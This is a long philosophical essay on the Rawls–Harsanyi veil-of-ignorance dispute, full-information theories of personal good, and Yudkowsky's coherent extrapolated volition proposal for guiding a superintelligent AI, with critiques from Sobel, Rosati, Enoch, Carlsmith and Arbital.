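*Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity* (Daskal, 2015) traces the dispute to continuity, an assumption of expected utility theory. Suppose that you prefer P to Q and Q to R. Continuity implies that there is some chance of R so small that you would accept it to get P instead of Q. In a fitting example from Harsanyi, you can take a dull, badly paid job in New York, or fly to Chicago for an excellent one and run a tiny risk of dying in a plane crash. Most people would fly, but under maximin you would have to stay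 in New York however safe the plane is.

A follower of Rawls could deny continuity for some losses and say that no increase in wealth is worth even a tiny risk of slavery. Daskal thinks this is the most natural reply to Harsanyi. He argues that it does not support the difference principle but may support part of Rawls's principle of equal liberty. This seems right, because a slightly lower income is the sort of loss that people risk every day.

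Harsanyi also questions the priority Rawls gives to basic liberties. He suggests that a poor country may be unable to start growing without a powerful government and perhaps some limits on civil liberties, and asks how a philosopher could tell its people that no amount of development would justify even the smallest restriction. Rawls allows limits on basic liberties only where a society cannot yet establish those liberties effectively and the limits help it become able to. Harsanyi would allow limits whenever the benefits were large enough.

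Harsanyi returned to these absolute priorities in his last essay on Rawls. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, report his warning that maximin could lead to redistribution extreme enough to set off a civil war. They note that economists have often used maximin to work out the best income taxes without getting extreme results, because high taxes weaken incentives, which limits how much it is worth taking from the rich. They also report that Harsanyi himself accepted some absolute priorities, such as the priority of moral duties over other interests.

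### Whether the thin veil is already impartial

Harsanyi's veil already stops choosers from favouring themselves, so one might suspect that Rawls hides more only to keep the parties from choosing utilitarianism.

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare made this charge in *Rawls' Theory of Justice* (1973), a review that "savaged" the book, according to Kuklick's *A Study of Canonization*. Hare distinguished an "economical" veil from a "lavish" one. The economical veil hides only which person each chooser is and lets them know everything else about their society and its history. Rawls's lavish veil hides those facts too. Hare argued that the economical veil is enough to make the choosers impartial, and that they would then reason much as utilitarians do.

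Rawls came to agree that a thinner veil would still allow impartiality. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) quotes a later essay in which Rawls writes that "considerably more information would be compatible with impartiality". Rawls defends the thick veil because he wants more from it than impartiality.

He explains this in *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory* (1980), lectures on how his theory draws on Kant. He says that with a thin veil, we start by giving the parties full information and take away only what would make them partial, whereas with a thick veil, we start by giving them none and add only what they need to reach a rational agreement. The thick veil therefore also excludes facts that would do no harm but that the parties don't need.

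Rawls starts from no information because of his view of autonomy, which he had already set out in section 40 of *A Theory of Justice*. Following Kant, he thinks people act autonomously when their principles express their nature as free and equal rational beings rather than the accidents of their situation. The economical veil would let the parties choose a principle because of such accidents, for example because their society happened to be rich or because most of its members wanted something.

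The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason for the thick veil that may appeal to people who do not share Kant's ideal. Principles of justice should help us criticize our society, including the desires people acquire by growing up in it. In a racially segregated society, many people may want segregation to continue. A chooser behind a thin veil gives these desires the same consideration as any others, even though injustice helped produce them. Harsanyi later excluded malicious preferences and corrected mistaken ones, but he needed additional rules to do so, because hiding the chooser's identity does not change what everyone else wants.

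The charge is half right, because Rawls does not need the thick veil to stop people favouring themselves, and he said openly that he wanted the original position to produce acceptable principles. But he also had a reason for the veil that does not depend on which principles it produces. Michael Moehler, in *The Rawls–Harsanyi Dispute* (2018), likewise argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree mainly about which moral ideals the choice should represent, and only secondarily about decision theory. Someone who cares about impartiality but not Kantian autonomy has little reason to prefer the thick veil.

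The argument about segregation gives us a reason to hide what people currently want, but not how many people would be rich or poor under each set of principles. If the parties knew those numbers, they could estimate their chances of being rich or poor.

### Buchak's cautious choosers

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that the parties should have those numbers. In *Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), she keeps Harsanyi's equal chances but changes how the parties use them. An expected utility calculation weights each outcome only by its probability. Buchak thinks a rational person may give worse outcomes more weight than that.

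Her method starts with the value of the worst outcome, the least the chooser can get, and adds the value of each possible improvement multiplied by r(p). Here p is the probability of doing at least that well, and r expresses the chooser's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious chooser might use r(p) = p², which gives less weight to improvements that may not happen.

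Consider again society A, whose three members have utilities of 2, 9 and 13, and society B, where they have 5, 6 and 7. With r(p) = p², the calculation is:

A: 2 + (2/3)² × 7 + (1/3)² × 4 = 5.56

B: 5 + (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5.56

This chooser is indifferent between A and B, whereas Harsanyi's would pick A and a follower of maximin would pick B. The formula p² gives the worst-off person five times as much weight as the best-off, but still gives everyone some weight. Buchak thinks we should be as cautious as is reasonable when we take risks for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, so the parties should give extra weight to whoever is worse off.

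Weithman objects that Buchak's parties need to know too much. To compare average utility with Rawls's principles, they would have to know how many people would end up in each social class under each. Those numbers depend on what wages would persuade people to become firefighters or teachers, how much people value their free time, and whether they envy their neighbours. Weithman suspects that nobody could work the numbers out in advance.

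Buchak had replied to this sort of worry in 2023. Suppose we discovered that a certain arrangement always puts 60% of people in the upper class and 20% in each of the other two. She argues that knowing this would not tempt anyone to favour themselves, so there is no reason to hide it from the parties.

Weithman agrees that it would not make them partial, but still wants to hide it. He expects any real regularity of this kind to hold only under particular economic and cultural conditions. Principles chosen because of it would apply only to societies where those conditions held, and could not be used to criticize those conditions. If class sizes depended on employers having unfair power over workers, for example, the parties would be taking that power for granted. He allows that Buchak's method may suit other problems, such as distributing scarce medical resources, where we need facts about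 a particular society.

His argument works well against giving the parties a description of their own society, but less well against giving them general knowledge of how class sizes vary with economic conditions. Rawls lets the parties know the general facts of economics, and in arguing for the difference principle he assumes that great inequalities tend not to last in a competitive economy with open opportunities. If the parties may rely on that, they could also use a well-supported theory that predicted class sizes under many conditions. They would still need some idea of which conditions were likely, and they cannot get that behind the thick veil.

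## What full information adds to one person's judgment

Buchak and Weithman disagree about how much people should know when they choose principles for a whole society. Full-information theories are only about what would be good for one person. Favouring yourself is no fault when the question is your own good, so there is no reason to hide from you who you are. The danger is that you may want the wrong things because you know too little.

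Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two examples of how what people want can differ from what would benefit them. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, but the two are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Someone else has no desire to taste pineapple but would love it. Sobel traces the usual remedy to John Stuart Mill, who proposed comparing two options by asking which one people prefer once they know both well. Full-information theorists apply Mill's test to a single person by imagining a version of that person who knows all their options well.

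### Sidgwick's forecast

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, worked out an early full-information account of a person's good in *The Methods of Ethics*. He saw that people often want things that turn out badly for them, such as champagne that is sure to disagree with them. He therefore considered defining a person's good as what they would desire if they had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. On this definition, a person's good over a whole life is what they would want on balance if they foresaw all the consequences of every course open to them and imagined each one fully.

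The forecast has to be emotional because people can know a fact without being moved by it. A drinker may know that he will have a headache tomorrow but care little about it while the champagne is in front of him. Sidgwick's forecast would make the headache feel as real to him as the champagne.

Sidgwick was not satisfied with the definition. It covers only which desires would prevail in an imagined, fully informed person, and he thought that calling something good also implies that reason directs us to pursue it. Many later writers kept the definition but dropped the claim about reason. Rawls, for instance, drew on the definition for his account of a rational plan of life.

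### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

The American philosopher Richard Brandt replaced Sidgwick's single act of foresight with a process he called "cognitive psychotherapy" in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). A person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, at times when they could affect the desire in question. Brandt limits the facts to those available in the person's own day. Nobody may use praise, rewards or their own prestige to push the person in one direction, because any change in the desire must come from the facts alone.

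Brandt expected this to work because he thought people learn many of their desires by association and can unlearn them in a similar way. Suppose a dog bit a man when he was four, and he has disliked dogs ever since. If he repeatedly and vividly pictures how most dogs behave, his dislike may fade. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this treatment or result from it. He wanted to correct desires that people pick up from false beliefs, untypical experiences, early deprivation, or the attitudes of their parents and culture.

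Brandt also accepted the odd consequence that the man's dislike of dogs counts as rational if it never fades, however often he reviews the facts. A desire can therefore pass Brandt's test because it fits the facts, or merely because the person acquired it too early to lose it.

### Railton's advisor

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton tries to show that values depend on facts we can investigate like other facts about the world. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for milk. He does not realize that he is dehydrated, that milk would make him feel worse, and that clear liquids would help. Railton imagines a version of Lonnie who has full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning. This informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids, and that is what makes them good for him.

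The output is therefore the informed person's advice. What the informed person wants for themselves would be a poor guide, because knowing everything changes what a person needs. The informed Lonnie has no use for a guidebook or a medical test, but the actual Lonnie might need both. Railton avoids this problem by asking what the informed Lonnie would want if he were about to be in the actual Lonnie's condition.

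The actual Lonnie can also discover his interests without an advisor. Zhuang (2025) explains in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that he might drink clear liquids by chance, feel better, and want them the next time he is ill. Railton thinks people's wants often move towards their interests in this way. This is part of his case for treating those interests as real facts, since they help explain what people do.

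An informed person can want things that are not good for her. A woman might know exactly what it is like to give a kidney to a stranger and still want to do it for the stranger's sake. Sobel says full-information theorists usually count only some informed desires towards a person's good, partly to leave room for self-sacrifice, but have found it hard to say which ones. CEV, which extends this sort of correction to all of humanity, is not limited to what is good for each person, so it can count the woman's wish to help the stranger.

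### The same facts in different forms

Brandt's instruction to picture the facts vividly works only if it matters little which vivid picture we use. In *Brandt's Definition of Good*, Velleman (1988) objects that we can represent the same facts in different ways, and that these representations move us differently.

A patient deciding whether to have an operation could read that nine in ten patients survive it, read that one in ten dies, or watch an accurate film of a surgeon at work. The two statements give her the same information, but she might want the operation after reading the first, hesitate after the second, and refuse after the film.

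Brandt could tell her to consider all three. She would still need to know how often to go back to each one, since he expects repetition to change what people want. She could watch the film until it no longer disgusts her, or repeat the good news until it no longer cheers her up. To say which result is correct, someone has to judge how much hope or disgust the operation deserves, and Brandt wanted to avoid that judgment by relying on the facts alone.

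The objection matters less when every accurate presentation of the facts leads to the same choice. Lonnie is unlikely to go on wanting the milk, however a doctor describes dehydration to him.

### Lives that nobody could compare

In the mid-1990s, Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that one person may be unable to take in all their options, however much time and intelligence they have. Sobel's example is a first kiss. To compare all the first kisses you might have had, your informed self would need to know what each would be like. But once it has experienced several, it can no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anybody.

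The appeal of a whole way of life can also depend on inexperience. A woman who grows up in a secluded religious community may love it partly because she has never seriously imagined living anywhere else. Her informed self also knows what it is like to be a banker in a large city, so she cannot join the community afterwards and find out what it is like for the woman who lacks that knowledge.

Sobel considered a remedy in which the informed self lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and gets all its memories back at the end. The forgetting works a little like a veil of ignorance, except that its purpose is to make the chooser better informed. It lets the self experience each life without memories of the others. But the self has to compare the lives after its memories return, when it is no longer inexperienced. It might remember the first kiss fondly or find it embarrassing, but either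 way it would be judging that kiss after having had many others.

Rosati thinks the comparison itself may be impossible. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her article, explains why by contrasting ice cream flavors with ways of life. You can try licorice and peach without changing your tastes. But if you choose between a life of close attention to other people's feelings and one of "resolute obtuseness", you also choose which sensibilities to develop, and most people can fully appreciate either life only if they already have the character for it. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that it would have no settled personality from which to prefer either.

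Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He is right, but a full-information theorist needs more than the possibility of such an advisor. If several are possible, each with a different character, they might recommend different lives despite knowing the same facts.

The order in which the advisor learns those facts may also matter. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, points out how much our values already depend on chance. For example, you might meet someone who loves the Stoics and is interested in crypto, move to another state with her, read Seneca and make libertarian friends. Two copies of you could eventually have all the same experiences and read all the same books, yet end up with different values because the order was different.

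### Whether to take the advice

Rosati argues that even if there is only one advisor and its advice is clear, the person might have no reason to care about it. Her example, in Norlin's summary, is a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how this hurts them, her advisor needs empathy, and an advisor with empathy may want her to stop. But if the woman has no empathy herself, the advice may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate does not have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary self obsessed with chocolate wants her to.

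Railton has a good answer to the case of the pie. The advisor knows that the actual woman hates chocolate, so it would not want her to order the pie, even if it would enjoy one itself. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, notes that even Sobel has called the move to advice "a step in the right direction".

The case of the friends is harder to answer, because there the advisor's knowledge has changed what it cares about. Don Loeb, whom Fumagalli quotes, doubts that a fully informed counterpart's wishes, even those for the actual person, could have any bearing on that person's good, because the two would be so different. Sobel worried that an advisor might think of returning to ordinary ignorance as we think of severe brain damage, and conclude that its actual self would be better off dead. Railton could require the advisor to be kind or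 to respect ordinary lives, but then its advice would depend on those qualities as well as on what it knows.

Rosati also objects that full-information theories identify people with their current motives, and so cannot properly help someone decide what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals can be among their motives. The woman who criticizes her friends may wish she were more considerate, and then her advisor appeals to something she already cares about. If she has no such wish, Rosati's objection still applies.

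### If desire makes things good, why correct it?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, raises a problem that would remain even if a perfect advisor were possible. Cleaning a watch and charging its battery makes sense because the watch is supposed to track the time, which does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever your watch showed, the watch could not be wrong and you would have no reason to repair it.

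Full-information theorists generally say that something is good for a person because that person would want it in the right conditions. Enoch asks why the conditions have to be right. If informed desires are better at tracking what is good, then something other than desire makes it good. If desire alone makes things good, the woman's wish to marry her sweetheart should count as it is. Full-information theories give more believable answers about the marriage and the pineapple, but Enoch thinks this is not enough, because one could build many different theories that give the same answers.

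Enoch also considers the defence that the theory may simply describe what people already do, which is trust their wants more when they know an option well. He replies that most people think of value as independent of what they want, so they trust informed wants as evidence of it. He makes one important concession, to philosophers who say that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer a replacement for it. Sobel points out that Brandt and Railton both offered their theories as such replacements.

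Sobel's own answer starts with a test to find out which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have the taster rinse their mouth between flavours and vary the serving order, so that the taster knows what each flavour is really like. They can do this without an opinion about which flavour should win. In the same way, Sobel says, full information tells a person what an option would be like, which is a fact about the world and not about what is good. A desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, a desire for something else, as when the woman wants the marriage she imagines, which she cannot have.

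Enoch also assumes that a theory based on desire should start with actual desires, since a person's good should not be alien to them. Sobel replies that informed desires need not seem alien. Visitors to a town ask locals where to eat, and it would be strange to refuse to ask because the answer might give them a new desire.

This is a good answer, but it justifies less than some theorists want. It justifies correcting someone's picture of their options, but not making them calmer, kinder or more consistent, unless they need these qualities to see the options accurately. It also depends on the perfect forecast. Sobel accepts that an idealization loses this justification if it cannot provide such a forecast, and his own example of the first kiss suggests that nobody could have one for every option. His answer to Enoch therefore works best for choices like Lonnie's, where the person can know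 what each option would be like. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

In some of these cases, we may not need to correct what people ultimately want. Lonnie already wants to feel better, and the facts show him how. Donald Hubin, whom Sobel discusses, would count only what people actually want for its own sake and use information to find the means to it. Carlsmith suspects that idealization owes some of its appeal to examples like this, because people mistake it for the familiar task of finding better means to an end.

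Zhuang tests Railton's theory on something people want for its own sake. David is miserable in a foreign country and feels like turning on the radio, which has only boring news. He does not know about a music festival nearby. Zhuang asks what would make the festival good for him. An answer that relies on what David himself finds good would be circular. If the reason is that he already loves music, the festival's value depends on his present state of mind, and Railton wanted it to be independent of that. If the reason is that he would love music once he was fully informed, it is unclear why this should matter to the actual David, who may feel nothing for music.

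Railton can answer much of this. He wants David's good to be independent of David's opinions about it, but it can still depend on his tastes. Railton thinks even moral properties are "objective, though relational". If David does not yet love music but would enjoy the festival once he was there, the case is like the pineapple. If he would enjoy it only after learning everything his advisor knows, the advisor can see that he would have a dull evening and would not send him. But Zhuang is right that facts about the festival do not make it good for David without some facts about what he likes.

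### How much information is enough

Many of these problems come from requiring complete information, so one response is to require less. Norlin suggests that "full information" could mean everything a person is capable of knowing. Rosati herself writes about "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams and David Lewis, who held similar theories, never required complete information. Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and Lewis required only that they be able to imagine the options accurately.

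Fumagalli defends a modest version for use in welfare economics. He distinguishes between the preferences people happen to have, the informed preferences they can form with accurate information and careful judgment, and the ideal preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited mental abilities. He thinks theories based on ideal preferences are untenable. Informed preferences can be incomplete or partly inconsistent, and how much a person needs to know may depend on the person and the choice. Someone choosing a painkiller might need to know only what it does and its side effects, while someone choosing a career would need to know much more.

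This avoids the advisor who has to live every possible life, but someone must now decide how much information is enough. Critics of preference theories say that nobody can do this without making value judgments. Sobel's answer to Enoch suggests that people should know enough to have an accurate picture of the options in front of them. Lonnie would need to know about milk and dehydration, but not what it is like to be a monk. But a modestly informed person may miss something good that they have never heard of, which full information was supposed to prevent.

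### Rival idealized selves

Joe Carlsmith imagines meeting a fully informed version of himself. He calls it "galaxy Joe" because it might need a brain the size of a galaxy to hold that much information. Galaxy Joe shows him its ideal world, which is full of light bouncing between tiny, mirror-like machines. It cannot explain the appeal to him, except to say that it is a bit like happiness, and it does not think the machines are conscious. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies. Galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake.

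If Joe's good is whatever his informed self would want, galaxy Joe ought to be right about it. But a different process of informing Joe might have produced a different galaxy Joe, and some processes would be closer to brainwashing than to learning. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that reading a certain novel, which contains no false statements or errors of logic, would turn them into an egoist. The altruist thinks of the novel as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it they would think it had opened their eyes. A full-information theorist has to say whether the altruist's informed self has read the novel.

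Carlsmith finds no satisfactory way to choose the idealization process. Requiring full information does not settle it, because a person could know all the facts and still not know how to resolve conflicts between the things they want for their own sake. The person's current preference may not settle it either, since they may be undecided or may favour a process that protects their present mistakes. Using the process that their idealized self would favour is circular, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could approve of the brainwashing.

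Carlsmith thinks most reasonable processes might lead to similar values, and that there could be patterns even without full agreement. For example, he expects few of his idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible. But he does not think we can count on more than that. He concludes that idealized selves are useful to consult, and that each of us has to decide how far to trust them.

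This gives up the claim that informed desires determine what is good for a person but keeps much of their practical use. Lonnie has good reason to trust his advisor, because a doctor could explain dehydration to him in a minute and he already wants to feel better. Joe would have to give up the puppies for something nobody can explain to him.

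## What coherent extrapolated volition adds for humanity as a whole

Galaxy Joe is an imagined version of one person. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed extrapolating the volition of everyone alive and having a very powerful AI act on the result. He needed a way to decide how far to trust an imagined self like galaxy Joe, and a way to combine billions of imagined selves who might want different things.

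Yudkowsky's essay starts with Fred and the two boxes. He lists several things you could do if Fred asked for box A and you knew the diamond was in box B. For example, you could tell him, quietly move the diamond to box A, or let him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. The Fred who knows where the diamond is differs so little from the real one that we simply say Fred wants box B, and hardly notice that we have imagined a different Fred.

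Yudkowsky then asks what Fred would say about a harder question, how to program an AI that is safe and good for people. Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. He would need years of education before he could answer, and he would have to face moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. Afterward, he might reject much of what his people believe. If he went through this twice, the two educated Freds would probably write different programs. But even the uneducated Fred has wishes that bear on the question. For example, he may not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want a machine to fill the solar system with them.

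### What each clause changes

Yudkowsky defines CEV, in what he calls poetic terms, as what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished ...", and "had grown up farther together".

The first clause adds facts, such as which box holds the diamond. The second adds reasoning. For example, someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, with no new facts about the world, they would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also includes thinking smarter in this clause, perhaps with extra neurons, which starts to change the thinker as well.

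The third clause changes a person's character. Suppose Fred has decided to murder Steve, and says he must because Steve hurts people. In fact, Fred hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. This hope would grow stronger over the years, and if he hated less, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

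More information might not have been enough, because Fred could read an accurate description of his hatred and go on hating Steve. The extrapolation has to reduce the hatred itself. Sobel's defence of full information does not justify this, because it supports only correcting people's understanding of their options. Yudkowsky relies instead on Fred's own wish to be a better person. That is a reasonable basis for changing Fred, but not for changing a man who is content with his hatred.

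The fourth clause adds that people grow up together. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to include people arguing with and learning from one another, rather than predict who each person would become in isolation. He hoped this would bring in the social forces that make people nicer. The extrapolation could leave out influences that people would not want to count, such as the most appealing possible trash television. Growing up together would expose people to arguments they would otherwise miss, but they would also pick up one another's prejudices. If they ended up agreeing, it would be hard to tell how much of the agreement came from the arguments.

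The later version on Arbital adds facts, arguments, self-knowledge and self-control, but has no clause about growing up together. This makes it closer to a full-information theory, although adding self-control still affects character. Arbital notes that it also raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

According to the rest of the 2004 sentence, the AI should use the predictions to act where people's wishes agree, count only the desires people would want it to count, and revise its own procedure if they would want that too.

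### Spread, muddle and distance

An extrapolation can be more or less trustworthy. Yudkowsky uses three measures for this, which he calls ad hoc and expected to replace.

- Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and nobody can predict it any better, your volition has spread.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. You would turn down the banana if you got it, and complain if you didn't.
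- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to you now. It is short if you would readily agree, medium if you would need a long education before the wish seemed obvious, and long if you would find it incomprehensible.

Fred's wish for box B is at a short distance from Fred, and Yudkowsky puts Fred's rejection of the murder at a medium distance. Galaxy Joe's love of mirror-like machines is at a long distance from Joe.

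Spread, muddle and distance all reduce what the AI may do in acting on a wish, and they reduce it much faster when the wish is to make something happen than when it is to prevent something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

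Under this rule, galaxy Joe could not easily get his machines built. But he also warned Joe that a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake, and the rule gives warnings more weight. Enough warnings might amount to an order, since forbidding everything except the machines is the same as demanding them. Yudkowsky's partial answer is to look at how much of the future a wish rules out. Steering into a narrow range of futures takes far more agreement than avoiding one, so galaxy Joe would gain nothing by phrasing his demand as a set of prohibitions. But the essay gives no way to measure these ranges.

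If spread and muddle are too high, the AI should leave the question open, ask a programmer, or shut itself down safely rather than guess.

Yudkowsky sets a stricter limit on people who want to help their friends than on a powerful machine. People should not go beyond what a friend would readily agree to, because humans predict one another badly and like to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". If a friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision. A powerful machine may go further, because a genie that warned Fred about a fatal wish and then granted it would hardly be helping him. This difference is defensible only if the machine predicts people much better than we do and lacks the human tendency to meddle.

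### Adding up humanity's wishes

Coherence, in Yudkowsky's sense, is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. It is not a majority vote. In his example, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel out a minor, muddled preference the other way held by 60%.

Yudkowsky gives no formula, but a rough calculation shows how a minority could block a majority. Suppose we multiply the percentage of people who have a wish by its strength, and count a muddled wish as weaker. If 60% of people have a wish with a strength of 1, and 10% have an opposing wish with a strength of 7, the minority's total is 70 and the majority's is 60.

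A sum like this needs a common scale for different people's wishes, which brings back the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi about comparing utilities. Yudkowsky says a wish counts for more if people have stronger emotions about it or a more settled philosophy behind it. Someone has to decide how to weigh emotion against philosophy, because a fanatic might feel strongly without much of a philosophy, while a calm person might have thought the matter through and feel very little.

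Arbital applies the idea to animals. In a future with a superintelligent AI, most people would gain very little from hurting animals, so a small group that strongly opposed it, such as vegans, should be able to prevent it without seizing control of the AI.

Yudkowsky thought extrapolation could bring people closer to agreement because it would correct the factual mistakes and poor reasoning behind many disagreements. He also argued that hatreds tend to cancel out when they conflict, as with India and Pakistan's hatred of each other, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. This is less reassuring for a small group that everyone else dislikes, because the hostile wishes against it would also add up.

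Yudkowsky did not assume that people would agree about everything. On the LessWrong forum's page about CEV, he writes that "coherent" describes the parts of an extrapolated volition the AI should act on. Where extrapolation could lead a person's or a group's wishes to several outcomes, the AI should keep those options open. Arbital gives the example of people who all want to avoid being killed by a paperclip machine but prefer different pizza toppings. The AI should protect them from the machine and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

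If people's wishes do not seem to agree on anything, the programmers may have chosen a bad method of extrapolation and can try another. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts, because programmers who kept trying could pick whichever result they liked. Arbital adds that after a dozen attempts, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose flaws were all hidden. Humanity may also not want anything in the required sense, in which case Yudkowsky thinks the attempt should fail.

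An AI could avoid much of this by giving each person their own wish. Yudkowsky thinks that might be a good system to end up with but a bad one to start with. It would still need rules about who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another, and nobody in it could change those rules for everyone. Humanity as a whole could later adopt an individual system, but people in an individual system could not switch back.

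Babies are a particular problem for the individual system. If the AI extrapolated only what is in a six-month-old's mind, the baby might never become anything like a human adult, because the idea that babies should grow into people comes from their parents and genes.

### What the ancient Greeks should have done

The simplest reason for adding knowledge is that people ask for things that would harm or disappoint them. In another of Arbital's examples, a friend asks for orange juice without knowing that the juice in the refrigerator is poisonous, so bringing it would not be helpful. A mistaken request to a very powerful AI could do far more damage.

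People's moral views may also be mistaken. Yudkowsky points out that slavery once seemed normal, and that black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus within living memory. He wants the AI to extrapolate far enough to find out which of our current practices will horrify us later. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

He also did not want programmers to make their own principles permanent, even good ones. He says that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. A short list would also leave out most of what people care about. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and an AI given only ten of them might keep people safe by taking away their liberty.

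Arbital makes the same point with the question of what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had built a superintelligence. Going by their own values, they would have told it to maximize glorious deaths in battle. Programmers today who told it to promote liberal democratic values might be making the same kind of mistake, if they would want to adjust their definition of those values after further discussion.

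The Greeks could not solve this by letting the machine's values change at random, since many changes are for the worse. They also could not ask it to predict what people would believe in a thousand years, because the machine would affect those beliefs, and by then people might have accidentally altered their brains so that they felt nothing but bliss. According to Arbital, the Greeks should have specified which kinds of change count as progress, namely those that would come from learning facts, considering more arguments and understanding oneself better.

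People might accept this method without agreeing about its results. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither wants a machine programmed with the other's number, but both might accept one that works out the answer from the evidence. The comparison is helpful but generous to CEV, because an electron has a mass whatever the scientists think, while CEV can only measure what people would want. Arbital also says it is unlikely that all humans have the same underlying moral questions.

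The Greeks would also have to decide whether to look at the result before putting it into effect. Looking could let them catch a programming mistake that might otherwise turn their world into paperclips, but they might see a future without glorious deaths in battle and cancel it. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no.

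Such a judge would have a hard job. Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 seeing the year 2000. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery was gone, but he thinks interracial marriage would disgust most of them. *Time to think about ASI constitutions*, a post from about January 2025 on rules for a superintelligent AI, objects that CEV might produce values that seem alien or undesirable to us now. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says that even a very good future is guaranteed to horrify us in some way. So the judge cannot treat horror as a sign that the machine has gone wrong, and it is not clear what other sign there would be.

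### Who chooses the first procedure

Programmers have to choose the procedure that first works out humanity's extrapolated wishes, because those wishes can't be consulted beforehand. Yudkowsky admits that this gives programmers a large influence: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

Anyone building an AI to follow coherent extrapolated volition has to decide whose wishes to include. Arbital proposes everyone now alive, partly because this is a simple boundary that takes in everyone who could object. If the living would want to add animals or the dead, the AI could do so later. A reader's reply on the same page lists alternatives, such as counting everyone who has ever lived, counting future generations, or weighting people by their current influence. The reader doubts that any of these is obvious enough to end the argument.

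Yudkowsky's main reply is that the programmers do not have to get everything right, because the first procedure can rewrite itself. It would determine what procedure people's extrapolated selves would prefer, and could replace itself with that one. They might prefer a constitution, or something that does not extrapolate wishes at all. He intended CEV as a way of asking what solution humanity wants, rather than as the solution itself.

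This helps with mistakes that the AI can detect using the first procedure. It may not help with the choice between two procedures if the AI would keep whichever one it started with. Suppose the question is whether to count heads or to weight wishes by their strength. As before, 60% of people have a preference with a strength of 1, this time for counting heads, and 10% have a preference with a strength of 7, this time for weighting. The rest do not care. If the programmers start with counting heads, the vote is 60 to 10 for counting heads. If they start with weighting, the totals are 60 for counting heads and 70 for weighting. In both cases the AI could change the procedure but keeps the one it was given.

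Yudkowsky wrote that different starting definitions might lead to different stable endpoints, or might all lead to much the same one. An AI could compare the endpoints to see whether one was obviously best. If several were satisfactory by their own standards, he did not mind which one humanity got, as long as it was a nice place to live. That attitude is sensible if the endpoints differ only as much as two pleasant countries do, but it is harder to accept if one of them protects animals and the other does not.

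Yudkowsky also changed his mind about part of the proposal while writing it, and after only two days he called the essay "already obsolete". He realized he had confused a first procedure for finding out what humanity wants with a set of rules for a pleasant world to live in. He moved the rules about coherence and influence into that set, because a first procedure that always demanded compromise might be almost impossible to improve. They could still be part of the first procedure if they did not get in the way. But the change makes the caution about cheesecake less of a safeguard, since a strong enough majority might be able to rewrite the procedure without it.

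### Yudkowsky's later doubts

Arbital's page on CEV recommends giving the first very powerful AI a limited task instead. In a note added to the page in 2023, Yudkowsky expressed even more doubt, in response to Thomas Cederborg's objection about how to combine people's wishes.

Arbital suggested borrowing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which participants bargain and can concentrate their limited influence on the issues they care about most. Bargainers need to know what happens if they fail to agree. In Bostrom's original version, each participant then has a chance of becoming dictator. Cederborg pointed out that this gives enormous power to anyone who really wants to make others suffer.

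The note illustrates this with a population in which 1% would create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the other 99% would all create the same heaven, with a value of 1, then the expected value to them of failing to agree is:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

For everyone except the cruel 1%, failed bargaining would be worse than nothing, so they would do better to give up the whole future than to let the bargaining fail. This gives the 1% the same kind of advantage as Braithwaite's trumpeter, who got extra evenings to play because he minded the noise less.

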